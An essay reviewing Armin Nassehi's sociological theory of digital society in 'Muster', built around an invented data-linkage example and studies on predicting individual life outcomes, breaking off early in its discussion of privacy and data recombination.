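# Armin Nassehi on data as a duplication of the world in "Muster"

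## What problem does Nassehi think digital technology solves?

Armin Nassehi is a professor of sociology at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. His book *Muster. Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* (2019), which Polity published in English as *Patterns* (2024), offers a theory of why digital technology spread so quickly into so many parts of life. Nassehi describes the digital as a duplication of the world in data, where people and machines can relate the data to other data. He argues that modern society was already digital in its structure before computers existed. He works in the tradition of Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), the German sociologist who held that society consists of communications and is divided into systems such as the economy, law and science. Nassehi finished the manuscript in April 2019, before generative AI was widely debated.

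Nassehi asks, "What problem does digitalization solve?" Most writing on the subject instead takes the technology as given and studies its effects on jobs, prices, privacy or the way people present themselves. Nassehi counts Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Steffen Mau's *The Metric Society* among such works. He does not dispute their findings, at least for the time being, but complains that they treat digitalization as an independent variable without explaining why it could take hold at all. His question rests on what he calls an intuition, that a technology succeeds only where it fits the structure of a society. Radio, for example, needed a centralized state, enough things worth saying, and millions of people who might buy a receiver to hear what was on the air. These circumstances made a radio audience fairly likely before one existed.

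Nassehi treats this as a functionalist question, which means that the analyst has to work out problem and solution together, rather than start with a list of social needs and look up which device meets each of them. If y is a function of x, he writes, neither may have an absolute value. Both are contingent, meaning that they could have been otherwise. He draws on the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, for whom the objects of knowledge become definite only through the relations in which the knower places them. Nassehi calls the problem that a technology solves its reference problem (*Bezugsproblem*). By "solution" he means only that things can go on, that one step can connect to the next. The question leaves aside causes, such as who invented the computer and for what purpose.

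In his preface, Nassehi reasons that digital technology would have disappeared long ago if it had not suited society. On that premise, anything that lasts solves some problem, so his method will always produce an answer. The risk is that the answer will be too vague to be shown wrong.

At the start of the first chapter, Nassehi identifies the reference problem as "the complexity and, above all, the regularity of society itself". He argues that modern society looks fluid and fast-moving but is stable, even predictable, in many respects. Its regularities, which he calls patterns, lie in the behaviour of many people and appear only when someone compares their data. A government that wants to plan for such a society, or a company that wants to sell to it, has to find the patterns first.

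### Ranks and function systems

To explain why a society's order can be hard to see, Nassehi contrasts two kinds of society (p. 39 of the German edition). In a society of ranks, everyone stood, as a whole person, somewhere on a single ladder. Jan Heilmann (2020), in a review for a German journal of sociological theory, adds that outward signs showed people's rank at every meeting. A lord and a peasant would have disagreed about the merits of the arrangement but described it in the same way. Nassehi writes that "above is above and below is below" whichever end one looks from, in a passage that Dittmar and Kirschsieper (2020) quote in their review, *Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft*. Rulers had to enforce this order and keep people loyal to it, but nobody had to discover it.

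Modern society has no such ladder. Following Luhmann, Nassehi sees it as divided into function systems, parts of society that each handle everything by their own distinction, which Luhmann called a code. The code is paying or not paying in the economy, true or untrue in science, and lawful or unlawful in law. This division is called functional differentiation, and part of what it means is that no single hierarchy ranks the systems. Dittmar and Kirschsieper report Nassehi's example of a book. A scientist wants to know whether its argument is logical, while in economic terms what matters is its price. Neither view outranks the other, and neither reveals the order of the whole. Nassehi concludes that once order is no longer trivial to observe, it becomes a problem in its own right, and he calls this the structural precondition for the emergence of the digital. Philipps (2020), in *Die Gesellschaft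 in digital erzeugten Daten verdoppelt*, takes him to mean that finding patterns in countable data makes the variety workable again, so that people can act on it.

Heilmann doubts that data can do this. In Luhmann's theory, the function systems see society differently because they use different distinctions. A court distinguishes lawful from unlawful, while a laboratory distinguishes true from untrue. No amount of data can turn one distinction into the other, so if the problem lies in the distinctions, more powerful analysis will not solve it.

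This objection seems right if Nassehi is read as claiming that data restore a view of society as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a more modest reading. Lindemann (2020), in *Die Brutalität der Codes*, describes how each system uses data for its own ends: companies evaluate platform users' data to place advertisements, and public authorities count citizens and births to plan housing and teaching posts. They only need to find regularities that nobody could have noticed by watching people go about their day. A table of data is enough for that, even without a view of society as a whole.

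### Statistics before computers

Nassehi insists that modernity has literally "always been digital." He uses "digital" to mean countable. On his account, all digital technology shares the capacity to connect data with data, and people could do that on paper.

His main case is the official social statistics that developed with the modern state, particularly the work of Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), the "social physicist" who was among the first to apply statistical methods to society. Quetelet wondered how much regularity there was in human behaviour, for example in marriage. Two people decide to marry, but once their marriage is recorded in a table, a statistician can combine it with other items, such as age, occupation or denomination. Nassehi argues that this recombination reveals regularities in what everyday reasoning takes for coincidence or private choice. He concedes that people already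 have a fair idea of which matches to expect, though they usually notice this only when a couple departs from it. Statistics puts such expectations into numbers, adds regularities that nobody had suspected, and makes both manageable for an administration.

This requires two things. Somebody must first recode typical features into a countable form, and some features must rarely or never combine with others. In an invented town, half the brides and half the grooms are Catholic and the rest are Protestant. If people married without regard to denomination, about half the couples would share one, and knowing the bride's denomination would not help a clerk guess the groom's. If nine couples in ten share a denomination, the clerk can make a good guess. The information lies in the combinations that hardly occur, which is why Nassehi calls the results of data processing statements about "the limits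 of combinatorics".

Dittmar and Kirschsieper report that in Nassehi's account the emerging nation states used such tables to calculate how much food or how many sewers a population would need. They also quote his summary, from page 62, that the centralization of rule in nation states, not the computer, produced data processing.

This is persuasive as history, and it supports the order of events that Nassehi needs, in which the demand for patterns came before the machine. But it requires a very wide concept of the digital. Heilmann objects that the concept covers both a clerk's tally and a self-learning algorithm and cannot distinguish them, although computers fundamentally change how data are produced, accessed and evaluated. The sociologist Dirk Baecker, another follower of Luhmann, summarizes Nassehi's digitalization as the modern production of statistical data in the search for correlations.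 In *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, Baecker starts instead from the translation of analogue values into digital formats and back, and so directs attention to the interfaces where the translation happens. His definition also extends well beyond computers, so Nassehi is not alone in using a wide concept. Still, with a concept this wide, "society was digital before computers" is a weaker claim than it seems, because it means only that modern states counted people and compared the counts.

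### Codes and binary data

Nassehi goes further and claims that digitalization is "unmittelbar verwandt" (directly akin) to the structure of society, which he calls perhaps the most important thesis of the book. He argues for this kinship through the codes in the fourth chapter. The reviewers who follow the argument closely place its core on pages 174 to 177.

The code of paying or not paying is about as simple as a distinction can be, and for that reason it applies to anything. Lindemann explains this with a sausage. A hungry person wants it because it tastes good, but in the economy all that counts is whether they pay. Even stealing the sausage falls under the code, since theft is a case of not paying. Once payment is established, Nassehi argues, there is hardly a limit to the forms that people can build on it, so simplicity (*Einfalt*) makes variety (*Vielfalt*) possible. The same goes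 for science, where researchers can use an enormous range of disputed theories and methods because everything they do ultimately refers back to the question of truth.

Computers also work with a single distinction, between 0 and 1, from which engineers have built text, images, music and markets. This leads to what Nassehi calls his general thesis (p. 177), that digital technology solves a problem of order similar to the one the function systems solve, which is how to develop many forms from a simple medium. He adds, "A differently built society would have had no use for digital technology." Digital technology applies the same principle in machinery instead of in social relations. As Dickel (2022) points out in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen*, this does not make it another function system like the economy or law. Dickel contrasts Nassehi's view that the computer is modern society's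 own structure in technical form with Baecker's view that it may end modern society and open the way to a "next society".

Nassehi's reference problem shifts during the book. In the first chapter, it is a regularity that people could not see. By page 176, it is the need to handle the relation between simplicity and variety, and the first problem could exist without the second.

Heilmann considers this second argument untenable on Luhmann's own terms, because most codes do not yield anything to count. Power and powerlessness, loving and not loving, and immanence and transcendence (the code of religion) produce no units with uniform intervals between them. Only payment plausibly does. A defender could reply that Nassehi claims only that codes and binary data are alike, and does not need the codes to generate data. This reply has some force, but it weakens the thesis, because the likeness does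 not explain why a society that has such codes should need digital data.

The other, more fundamental reason is that codes save people from having to process information. Luhmann observed that after a payment everyone can immediately forget why the buyer paid, and business continues. A data analyst instead keeps the purchase on record and relates it to the buyer's age, address or earlier purchases. Heilmann therefore argues that the variety codes make possible cannot be the problem that data analysis solves, because the code has already relieved the economy of dealing with those connections. In his view, codes and data analysis treat complexity in quite different ways.

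Other reviewers criticize the comparison on different grounds. Dittmar and Kirschsieper ask how the binary structure constrains a computer, since the code of science excludes whatever has no bearing on truth, whereas programmers can develop any software they like on a base of zeros and ones. Lindemann objects that technical codes have no meaning, unlike social codes, which always mean something to the people who use them. In *Digital Society as Pattern Recognition*, a review of the English edition, Belyaeva (2026) counts the compatibility of digital technology with modern society among the book's strengths, but wants a sharper distinction between the two kinds of binarity, because otherwise "digital" becomes too broad to be useful for analysis.

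Nassehi has arguably stretched the word "digital" already. He uses it to mean countable when he writes about Quetelet and two-sided when he writes about codes. Quetelet's tables were countable without being binary, and the distinction between lawful and unlawful is two-sided without being countable. Because the two arguments rely on different meanings of the word, the failure of the second does not refute the first.

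If Heilmann is right, digital technology has no special kinship with modern society, though the need for calculation remains. Modern societies contain regularities that their members cannot see unaided. States began looking for them with pen and paper, and computers made the search far easier. Heilmann allows that Nassehi's reflections on the uses of quantitative data keep their value without the functionalist link to modernity. Dittmar and Kirschsieper take the remaining thesis to be that anyone with a lot to calculate can make good use of a computer, which they find entirely convincing and almost trivial. This thesis no longer supports the claim about a differently built society because, as they note, population growth alone can create a need for calculation, even in a kingdom of lords and peasants.

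## In what sense do data double the world?

In Nassehi's theory, a society that needs to calculate also needs a second form of the world, made of data, to calculate with. His definition of the digital (pp. 33–34), which Philipps quotes, combines three operations.

Duplication (*Verdoppelung*) recodes the world as data. Recombination relates these data to other data, often gathered elsewhere for another purpose. Retranslation uses a relation found among the data to answer a question about the world. The definition needs all three, because records are only an archive until somebody compares them, and any correlation this reveals is only a number unless somebody can connect it to a question.

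### A second form, not a picture

According to Rolf (2020) in *Wer hat die digitale Deutungshoheit?*, Nassehi holds on page 105 that coding facts as data does not produce a picture of the world. The "duplication" is therefore not a copy that people could check for faithfulness to the original. A gym's billing file, for example, contains names, account numbers and dates, and looks nothing like people exercising. It is useful because staff can sort the members by date of joining or count how many left in March.

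Nassehi's student years provide an example of how a change of form can change what a writer can do with the same words. He typed his papers on a Robotron 202, an East German typewriter, and every correction stayed visible on the page. On his first computer, he could change a text at any point until he printed it, and his revisions left no mark. Rolf reports that later in the book (p. 132) Nassehi describes the digital as freeing objects from the material that carries them.

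A duplicate also normally comes after its original. Kropp and Braun, in *In digitaler Gesellschaft*, adopt Nassehi's idea of doubling but point out that devices now produce much data directly in digital form, without anyone converting an analogue value. Chatbots and simulations have no analogue counterpart. An online order, for instance, exists as a record before anyone takes a parcel off a shelf. So "duplication" is best understood as the claim that a second form exists alongside the first, whichever came earlier.

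### Two lists and sixty people

An invented example shows how the three operations work together. In a town of 1,000 adults, a bus company calculates fares with a ticket app, which records that 200 people changed their evening route this spring. The local gym's billing file records that 100 people cancelled their membership. Both sets of records are traces, which an activity leaves behind whether or not anyone meant to make them.

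One adult in five changed route. If changing route had nothing to do with leaving the gym, we would expect 20 of the 100 gym leavers to have changed route. But when an analyst joins the two lists by name, 60 people are on both.

| | Cancelled gym | Did not cancel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed route | 60 (20 by chance) | 140 (180 by chance) | 200 |
| Kept route | 40 (80 by chance) | 760 (720 by chance) | 800 |
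| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The analyst then adds the address records for the following year. Of all 1,000 people, 80 (8 per cent) move house. Of the 60 on both lists, 45 (75 per cent) move, compared with only 35 of the other 940 (under 4 per cent).

Neither the bus company nor the gym could find the 60 from its own list alone, because totals of 200 and 100 are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 100 people. The gym could get part of the way by checking its list against the address records, where it would find that at least 45 of its 100 former members had moved, but that would already be a recombination.

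The 60 can't see the pattern either. One of them has signed a lease across town and knows why he left the gym. Another has been spending her evenings at a new partner's flat and has not thought about moving. Each knows their own reasons, but not that 59 other people made the same two changes, that 20 would be expected to by chance, or that three in four will move. These are facts about a group, and nobody can discover them by thinking about their own life.

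So far the analyst has only a fact about rows in a table. It becomes an answer once somebody has a question, for example when a removal firm wants to know whom to send an offer to. This retranslation can fail even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose the bus company renumbered a line and the app logged all its passengers as having changed route. Nothing in the table would show that these people had done nothing new. Nassehi is aware of this difficulty and, according to Philipps, writes that analysts of digital data first have to establish the connection to the world.

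### Why data refer to other data

The number 60 is remarkable only because the analyst expected 20, a figure that comes from the same table. An entry such as "changed route" means little until someone compares it with other entries. In *Armin Nassehi: Complexity Not Capitalism*, Alan Shapiro translates Nassehi's statement of this point as "the contexture of data refers to nothing other than itself."

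The phrase "data as observers", from a section heading in the third chapter, sounds odd outside Luhmann's theory. For Luhmann, to observe is to draw a distinction and mark one side of it, which requires neither eyes nor a mind. A form with one box for "member" and another for "former member" is enough. Belyaeva describes Nassehi's data as second-order observers because they capture differences suitable for further processing, not things in themselves. Second-order observation is Luhmann's term for observing observations. In the example, the gym has already sorted people into members and former members, and the analyst works with this sorting without meeting anyone who trains there.

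The other phrase is "the trace of the trace". It recalls the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, whom Nassehi cites in a passage that Shapiro translates. For Derrida, a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, so following up a sign leads to more signs. Data work in much the same way. The ticket app's entry is a trace of a bus journey, and membership of the group of 60 is a trace of two such entries. The analyst created the category "changing route and leaving the gym" by joining the lists; nobody in the town had performed it as a single act.

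Nassehi supports this with an argument about knowledge in general. To find out whether our minds perceive the world correctly, we would need a "perception-free perception of the world" (again in Shapiro's translation) to compare with our own, and we have none. We therefore always deal with a doubled reality and cannot close the gap between original and image, though in practice we cross it all the time. Likewise, if the bus company's manager doubts the app, she can check the driver's log or ask passengers, but either way she gets more records.

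Shapiro accepts the premise, but in his reading Nassehi turns an insight about the gap into a justification for pragmatism, so that data become the proper account of the world by default. The objection has some force, because the lack of a data-free standpoint does not make all data equally good. The manager who compares the app with the driver's log may well discover the renumbered line, even though she is comparing one duplicate with another. The argument rules out a final check against the bare world, but it allows the ordinary checks that retranslation depends on.

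### Many duplications of one world

Nassehi titles the third chapter "Multiple Duplications of the World", and the plural comes from his theory of society. As Lindemann explains, the world already exists in as many versions as there are function systems. When someone cancels a gym membership, this is a lost payment in the economy and the end of a contract in law. Digital technology adds another version, made of data.

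Unlike the others, the added version lies across the function systems, and people working in any of them can draw on it. Lindemann lists the patterns they may find in shopping, travel, family planning and leisure. Rolf quotes Nassehi's description of data as the "Spielmaterial" (material to play with) for the search for patterns (p. 148), whether the searchers' interests are economic, political or medical.

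In the invented town, a removal firm would use the 60 names to sell its services. The council might use the same table to estimate how many flats will change hands, and a sociologist might ask whether people loosen their ties to a neighbourhood before they leave it. All three retranslate the same finding about these 60 people into different answers. The sociologist's answer has to be true, while the firm is satisfied if enough people book a van.

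This mobility counts against the similarity Nassehi sees between data and codes. Dittmar and Kirschsieper remark that he himself describes a net of data stretching over the whole of society. Codes keep systems' operations separate, so no payment can make a theorem true, but a seller, a planner and a scientist can all use the same gym billing record. Belyaeva connects this with the way duplicates return to ordinary life, for example as a rating, a refused loan, a diagnosis or police attention. The same person can be under economic, legal and medical observation at once.

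### What cannot be measured

Lindemann objects that data can duplicate every kind of phenomenon only because digital technology reduces each one to its measurable properties, a point Nassehi does not make explicitly. The gym's file records the date on which a member left, but not the bad knee, the quarrel with a trainer or the slow loss of interest that came before. The gym could add a field for reasons, but somebody would have to choose the options, and a member who could not explain her boredom would tick "other". As a result, according to Kropp and Braun, people lose sight of what is hard to record and then treat the unambiguous results of a calculation as reality.

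The claim that data are a recoding of the world, not a picture of it, partly answers this objection. Leaving out half the scene makes a picture bad, but a recoding was never meant to be complete, so data aren't unfaithful just because they leave things out. Retranslation remains a problem, because an analyst can only answer questions that the recorded properties bear on. The removal firm can use the 60 names to decide where to send its offers, but the gym can't learn from them why people were unhappy there.

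Nassehi also defends reduction in general, in a passage on people and society that Lindemann quotes (p. 92). He argues that people gain enormous freedom when others treat them, in certain situations, merely as carriers of information. If society took in people as whole human beings, he says, women would be confined to being women and black people to their skin colour. Lindemann replies that regarding someone as a whole human being means not reducing her to one feature, and that people suffer plenty of discrimination in society as it is. For data, Nassehi's defence works best while records are kept separate. A gym that wants only a monthly fee need not know where its members spend their evenings, but anyone who combines its membership list with records of their whereabouts does know.

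### Clerks and learning machines

Heilmann criticizes the definition for being so broad that it covers both hand counts and self-learning algorithms. This breadth seems harmless in the case of the 60, since a clerk with two card indexes could find them in a day or two. But the clerk would first have to think of comparing bus routes with gym memberships. With 1,000 lists, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a computer can compare them all even if nobody has a reason to expect a result.

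The larger search also affects how far people should trust a result. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a striking overlap by luck, about 500 pairs will show one, and the analyst has to separate these from the real patterns. A clerk who compares one pair for a good reason hardly has this problem. Heilmann is therefore right that the difference is one of kind, at least in what people can find and how far they should trust it. He adds that earlier work on digitalization in Luhmann's tradition, which starts from advances in computing, no longer applies under such a general definition.

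Lindemann would drop the word "digitalization" here and speak instead of networked, automated technologies for collecting, storing and evaluating data, because in her view it is the use of these technologies that exposes the patterns in people's lives. Her term is clumsy, but unlike Nassehi's definition, it distinguishes a clerk's work from a computer network's.

Nassehi does draw the distinction elsewhere in the book. Rolf reports that he contrasts older pattern recognition, which compares new cases with stored patterns, with AI that works by probabilities, approximations and hypotheses, and that he regards this kind of AI as the real innovation. Belyaeva finds the same theme in the chapter on learning technology, where machines work by abduction, guessing at a hypothesis that would explain what they have registered, and adapt through feedback. Nassehi leaves the distinction out of his definition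 so that the definition also covers the early statisticians.

Heilmann's other complaint applies to clerk and computer alike. He thinks Nassehi equates statistical correlations with social theory, although a correlation explains nothing and theory begins only when someone explains the pattern. Knowing that 45 of the 60 moved doesn't explain why they did. They may have found new jobs or partners, or rents may have risen on one side of town. The removal firm can use the pattern without knowing the reason, which a sociologist has to find. Nassehi calls much of digitalization sociological in its way of thinking, but grants that it is mostly practised by companies, states and other organizations, not sociologists. Belyaeva takes this to mean that the two are similar but not the same, since commercial data analysis usually lacks tested hypotheses and theoretical responsibility. On her reading,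 the comparison survives Heilmann's complaint, but sociology can expect only raw material from such analysis, not finished knowledge.

### Filters and owners

Philipps considers the duplicate from the standpoint of a working researcher. Large data sets are full of noise, so researchers must filter, trim and limit the data before they can find anything. In automated text analysis, for example, they rely on linguistic theories, language statistics and classification methods. These prior assumptions help determine which patterns they find.

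The bus company's list depends on what somebody decided to count as a changed route. If one evening on a different bus is enough, the list may grow to 500 names, most of them people who made a single trip to the cinema. If the rule requires three months on a new line, the list may shrink to 50, and 60 people could no longer be on both lists. Neither rule falsifies anything, but the table does not show that the analyst had to choose one.

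As Philipps observes, Nassehi does not directly say how sociologists should filter, but he does insist on asking how society processes digital data in meaningful ways (p. 211). Philipps builds on this to advise researchers to draw on the differing interpretations of various social groups, not just their own assumptions. Nassehi's own wording also leaves more room for the objection than his talk of discovery suggests. In the introduction he writes that digitalization "recognizes or generates" latent patterns, and in a passage Rolf quotes (p. 147), he describes the patterns that people compute as those "mit denen sich etwas anfangen lässt" (that one can do something with). By that standard, a filter is good if it produces usable patterns. That is enough for the removal firm, but a researcher who wants to know whether the pattern would still appear under a different filter has to test that separately.

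Access is a harder problem, because platforms own most of the data of interest to sociologists. Some let researchers download a selection through a technical interface, but Philipps points out that researchers cannot decide in advance what the platform records. They have to work out afterwards which of the available metadata might count as traces of the practice they want to study. Researchers can sometimes find ingenious ways to do this, and Philipps mentions a study that used plagiarism-detection software to distinguish types of organization in social movements. He also notes that Nassehi's examples mostly come from everyday situations such as online shopping and choosing music, where the platform already has both the data and a use for them. Shapiro likewise asks how sociology is supposed to get data held by large corporations.

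Nassehi says in his introduction that it is beyond dispute that capital becomes concentrated along with data (p. 12 of the English edition), but he treats such matters as side issues. Belyaeva objects that his theory pays too little attention to ownership and to who gains the right to profit from the patterns. In the invented town, even the existence of a pattern to profit from depends on ownership, because the bus company and the gym hold one list each, and only someone who can obtain both will find the 60.

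## Why are people more predictable than they assume?

Anyone who does find the 60 knows something about them that none of them knows. Nassehi thinks that people throughout modern society misjudge their own choices in this way. In Heilmann's summary, they attribute to their individuality choices that data would link to the groups they belong to. He calls this "analogue blindness".

### Spouses, shopping and songs

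Nassehi's example of the choice of a spouse (pp. 57–58) suits the argument well, because few decisions feel more personal. A teacher might marry a doctor she met at a friend's party because he made her laugh and they had read the same books. Those reasons are true, and they explain why she chose him from among the people she met, but not why there was no roofer among them. Most of the guests had been to university, as a teacher's friends often have, and the books were the kind that pupils read at a certain kind of school. A statistician who compares thousands of marriages can make a fair guess at one partner's education from the other's.

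Online shops and music services rely on the same kind of comparison. In Philipps's account of Nassehi's examples, a platform relates a customer's repeated purchases to other online behaviour, finds groups of buyers who behave alike, and tailors its offers to them. A listener may think her taste is entirely her own and still like a song the service picked because strangers with similar playlists had played it. These examples illustrate the idea, but they don't show how often listeners skip the recommended songs.

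Dittmar and Kirschsieper quote Nassehi's statement that the discovery of these patterns may be the strongest empirical proof of a society, a social order that comes before the behaviour of individuals (p. 50). Heilmann's objection that a correlation is not yet an explanation is particularly relevant here, because Nassehi is explaining the patterns by a social order. Suppose teachers marry doctors simply because people enjoy the company of those who share their interests. The pattern would then be the sum of many private preferences, and no social order would have to come first. Or suppose teachers would be just as happy with roofers but never meet any. In that case, schools, workplaces and rents would have limited whom they could meet before anyone fell in love. Since both explanations fit the same data, a sociologist could try to separate them by studying people who have similar interests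 but move in different circles, but would need a theory to see that this was worth checking.

Nassehi could answer that shared interests also have a social origin, and the teacher's reading suggests that he would often be right. But that is a further claim about how people acquire their tastes, and the marriage table contains no evidence for it.

### Stable rates and restless lives

If patterns like these are common, society must be steadier than it looks. Nassehi writes of its "strange stability" (p. 42), a phrase that Dittmar and Kirschsieper quote. Scheffer (2020), who compares Nassehi's book with Baecker's work in *Mustern oder netzwerken?*, reports that Nassehi opposes equating the digital with social life becoming more fluid in general. Nassehi suspects that people who describe modern life as a series of projects rely too much on society's descriptions of itself (p. 43).

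Baecker comes to the opposite conclusion. In Scheffer's account of his view, people on digital platforms constantly form and drop ties, often with a single click. Communities gather around a topic and disperse, and the world becomes fast, fragmented and hard to predict. Scheffer attributes the disagreement largely to emphasis. He thinks empirical research will have to decide whether digitalization intensifies society's existing structure or overturns it.

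Up to a point, both sociologists can be right. In the invented town, 80 of the 1,000 adults move house in one year. If another 80 move the year after, many lives have changed, but the rate is still 8 per cent and the council can plan with it. Nassehi's argument depends on stable rates, which can exist even when people's lives are very unsettled. It would be much weaker if the patterns themselves dissolved as quickly as Baecker's communities. An analyst who learned this spring that people who leave the gym and change bus routes tend to move house could then not use the finding next spring.

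### The third discovery of society

Nassehi calls the digital exposure of these patterns the third discovery of society (p. 50). The first took place in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Dittmar and Kirschsieper identify it with the rise of official social statistics, while Belyaeva describes it as the political and legal formation of a society that people came to see as governable. The two accounts are compatible, because a government that wants to shape a population has to count it first.

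The second discovery came in the mid-twentieth century, when reformers tried to redesign societies that were becoming more liberal, for example by opening education to previously excluded groups. According to Dittmar and Kirschsieper, the social structure resisted these reforms, and this resistance made the structure visible (pp. 47–48). Belyaeva also includes the anticolonial movements in this period and says that attention turned to social differences.

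The third discovery of society needs no reformer, because people leave evidence behind whenever they shop, travel or listen to music, and both companies and states look for it. The reviewers Dittmar and Kirschsieper report another difference, which Nassehi mentions only in his chapter on privacy. The early statisticians were interested in the average person, for whom a state could plan, whereas users of big data look for special groups and individual cases that they can address. The reviewers still think that Nassehi stresses the similarities between the discoveries too much, and that it matters considerably who discovers society and what they want to do with the discovery.

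Sociologists had long known about such regularities. Belyaeva points out that early statistics showed them in marriages, crimes, illnesses and deaths, and that sociologists considered them compatible with people's sense of acting freely. On her reading, Nassehi goes further by claiming that digitalization builds this knowledge into how society operates every day. For example, people who have never read marriage statistics now see recommended purchases when they use a shopping app.

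### Taking offence

Nassehi considers this discovery humiliating ("demütigend", p. 50) for modern individuals. They are used to thinking that they direct their own lives, and now they can see how regular and calculable their behaviour is. He regards this as one explanation for the widespread discomfort with digital culture. In Scheffer's reading, people are uneasy mainly because data expose the supposedly individual as a mere pattern.

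Lindemann sums up the message, with some irony, as the news that we are predictable "Sozialautomaten" (social automata), and says she doesn't take it so personally. She suspects this is because she thinks about social life in terms of the body and of habitus, a term the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made prominent for the lasting ways of acting and judging that people acquire through their upbringing and social position. A body is always exposed to its surroundings and to other people's touch, so a person is only partly sovereign. Someone who starts from this view expects to be fairly predictable and can respond practically, as Lindemann does by giving platforms as little data as possible.

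She accepts that people are predictable and disputes only that this has to hurt. The teacher's love of certain books may come from her school and still be her own. The teacher would have reason to feel humiliated only if she believed that a taste can't be her own if something outside her explains it. Some people probably do believe this, and Nassehi may be right that modern culture encourages them to, but their humiliation then comes from the belief as much as from the data.

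### One person out of sixty

The data are also a limited guide to any one person. In the invented town, 45 of the 60 people who had changed their bus route and left the gym moved house in the following year. An analyst who forecasts a move for all 60 is wrong about 15 of them and misses 35 of the 80 people who moved, who were not in the group. The analyst is right about 950 of the 1,000 adults, but a forecast that nobody will move is right about 920, only 30 fewer.

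As a group grows, its total becomes easier to predict, though each member's behaviour stays as uncertain as before. Suppose each person has a 75 per cent chance of moving house, independently of the others. Among 60 people, the number of movers will be between 39 and 51 about 95 per cent of the time. Among 6,000 people, it will be between roughly 4,430 and 4,570 just as often, which is within 2 per cent of the expected 4,500. A removal firm with 6,000 names can therefore work out quite precisely how many vans it needs, but if it predicts that a particular person will move, it still has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

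In Nassehi's account, governments can do most of their planning, and companies most of their selling, with group totals. Group totals are not enough to explain the humiliation, which depends on people recognizing their own behaviour as calculable. A person who learns that three in four people like her will move has learned something about her situation, but she may well be among those who don't move.

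### Forecasts of real lives

In real life, the errors are larger than in the invented town. All the studies that measured them appeared after Nassehi's book, and none was designed to test it, but they are directly relevant to how predictable individuals are.

The Fragile Families Challenge was a 2017 competition whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, for which interviewers questioned more than 4,200 families six times. Competitors submitted 160 models, using data from the child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than predicting the average for everyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists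 best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs.

These scores are the share by which a model reduces the average squared error, so even a score of 0.23 makes the typical error only about 12 per cent smaller. The pattern in the invented town would score 0.39 if the analyst gave each of the 60 a 75 per cent chance of moving and everyone else a chance of just under 4 per cent. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* that the best entries in the competition only modestly outperformed an expert's four-variable linear regression.

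Because six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, Cantrell and colleagues used the same study to predict 484, ranging from whether a teenager had taken honours courses to whether the home was dark inside. They prepared more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure was typically little better than a very simple one. However, they used only 2,121 families because they had set aside the other half of the sample for a later check. With so many variables and so few families, a model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns.

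Data on an entire country should reduce that problem. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report on a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020. The 147 participating researchers first worked with a survey sample of 1,382 people, and a smaller group then used official registers covering about 6 million.

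The best model based on the registers identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child. Of the people it predicted would have a child, only 55 per cent did. That is well above the 15 per cent among everyone in the registers, so a list of these people would be useful to a company that sells prams. But each person on it was only slightly more likely than not to become a parent in those three years. An even larger population would hardly have helped, because Sivak and colleagues found that the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. A large language model trained on descriptions of people's lives did slightly worse than the winning model, which combined many decision trees. The five best models all missed the same 21 per cent of parents.

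Forecasts of people's lives can fail because of chance rather than individuality. How soon couples who try for a child conceive is partly luck, some pregnancies end early, and contraception sometimes fails. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and this kind of chance determined who had a child. They scored forecasts by combining the share of parents found with the share of predicted births that happened, where 1 is perfect. In the simulation, even a model given all three characteristics scored only 0.88 to 0.96, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model based on the registers scored 0.59. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains part of the error, but a large gap remains, which may come from poor data and methods or from other kinds of chance.

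Nassehi's own examples involve easier predictions. A music service only has to guess the next song, can use traces it records itself, and loses almost nothing when the listener skips a song. Surveys and registers contain few such traces, so the two competitions don't show how well a platform could predict its users' lives. But success at choosing songs isn't evidence that anyone can predict whom the listener will marry.

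The Dutch survey is a more direct problem for Nassehi because it recorded what people expected of themselves. When the best model predicted a birth, it was right 91 per cent of the time, and it identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child. Much of this success came from a single question, whether and when people intended to have children. A forecast using only that question scored 0.64, against 0.76 for the best model, and only 38 per cent of the submitted models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed the intentions from two of the models, both performed substantially worse.

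On this matter, then, people knew something about their own future that the other data could not supply. Nassehi could reply that the wish for a child is itself a social pattern, which depends on age, having a partner and what friends are doing. That is plausible, but if these circumstances largely determined the wish, a model that included them should have predicted just as well without data on the wish itself. The two models could not, even with the survey's many other variables, at least in a sample of this size.

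## What becomes of privacy when data can be recombined?

A forecast can change how others treat a person even if it is often wrong. Suppose an internet provider in the invented town obtains a list of the 60 people who changed their bus route and left the gym. Three in four of them will move house within a year, so the provider doesn't offer any of them its cheapest contract, which it reserves for customers who stay at one address. Fifteen people lose the discount even though they won't move that year. The other 45 lose it because of a move they hadn't mentioned to the provider and some hadn't yet planned.

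Nassehi discusses privacy in his eighth chapter, "Endangered Privacy" (pp. 293–317), which opens with a section titled "The improbability of informational self-determination". Informational self-determination is the German constitutional right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. In Luhmann's vocabulary, something is "improbable" if it happens only under special conditions and so cannot be taken for granted. In his preface, Nassehi complains that scholars adopt terms such as "data self-determination" and "protection of privacy" uncritically.

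### Consent to one list at a time

Recombination is one reason people find the right hard to exercise. Each of the 60 agreed to let the bus company record journeys to calculate fares and the gym keep a billing file. Both records are harmless, and a careful person could have read both sets of terms and found nothing to object to. Neither company could have described the forecast when asking for consent, because it arose only from joining the records.

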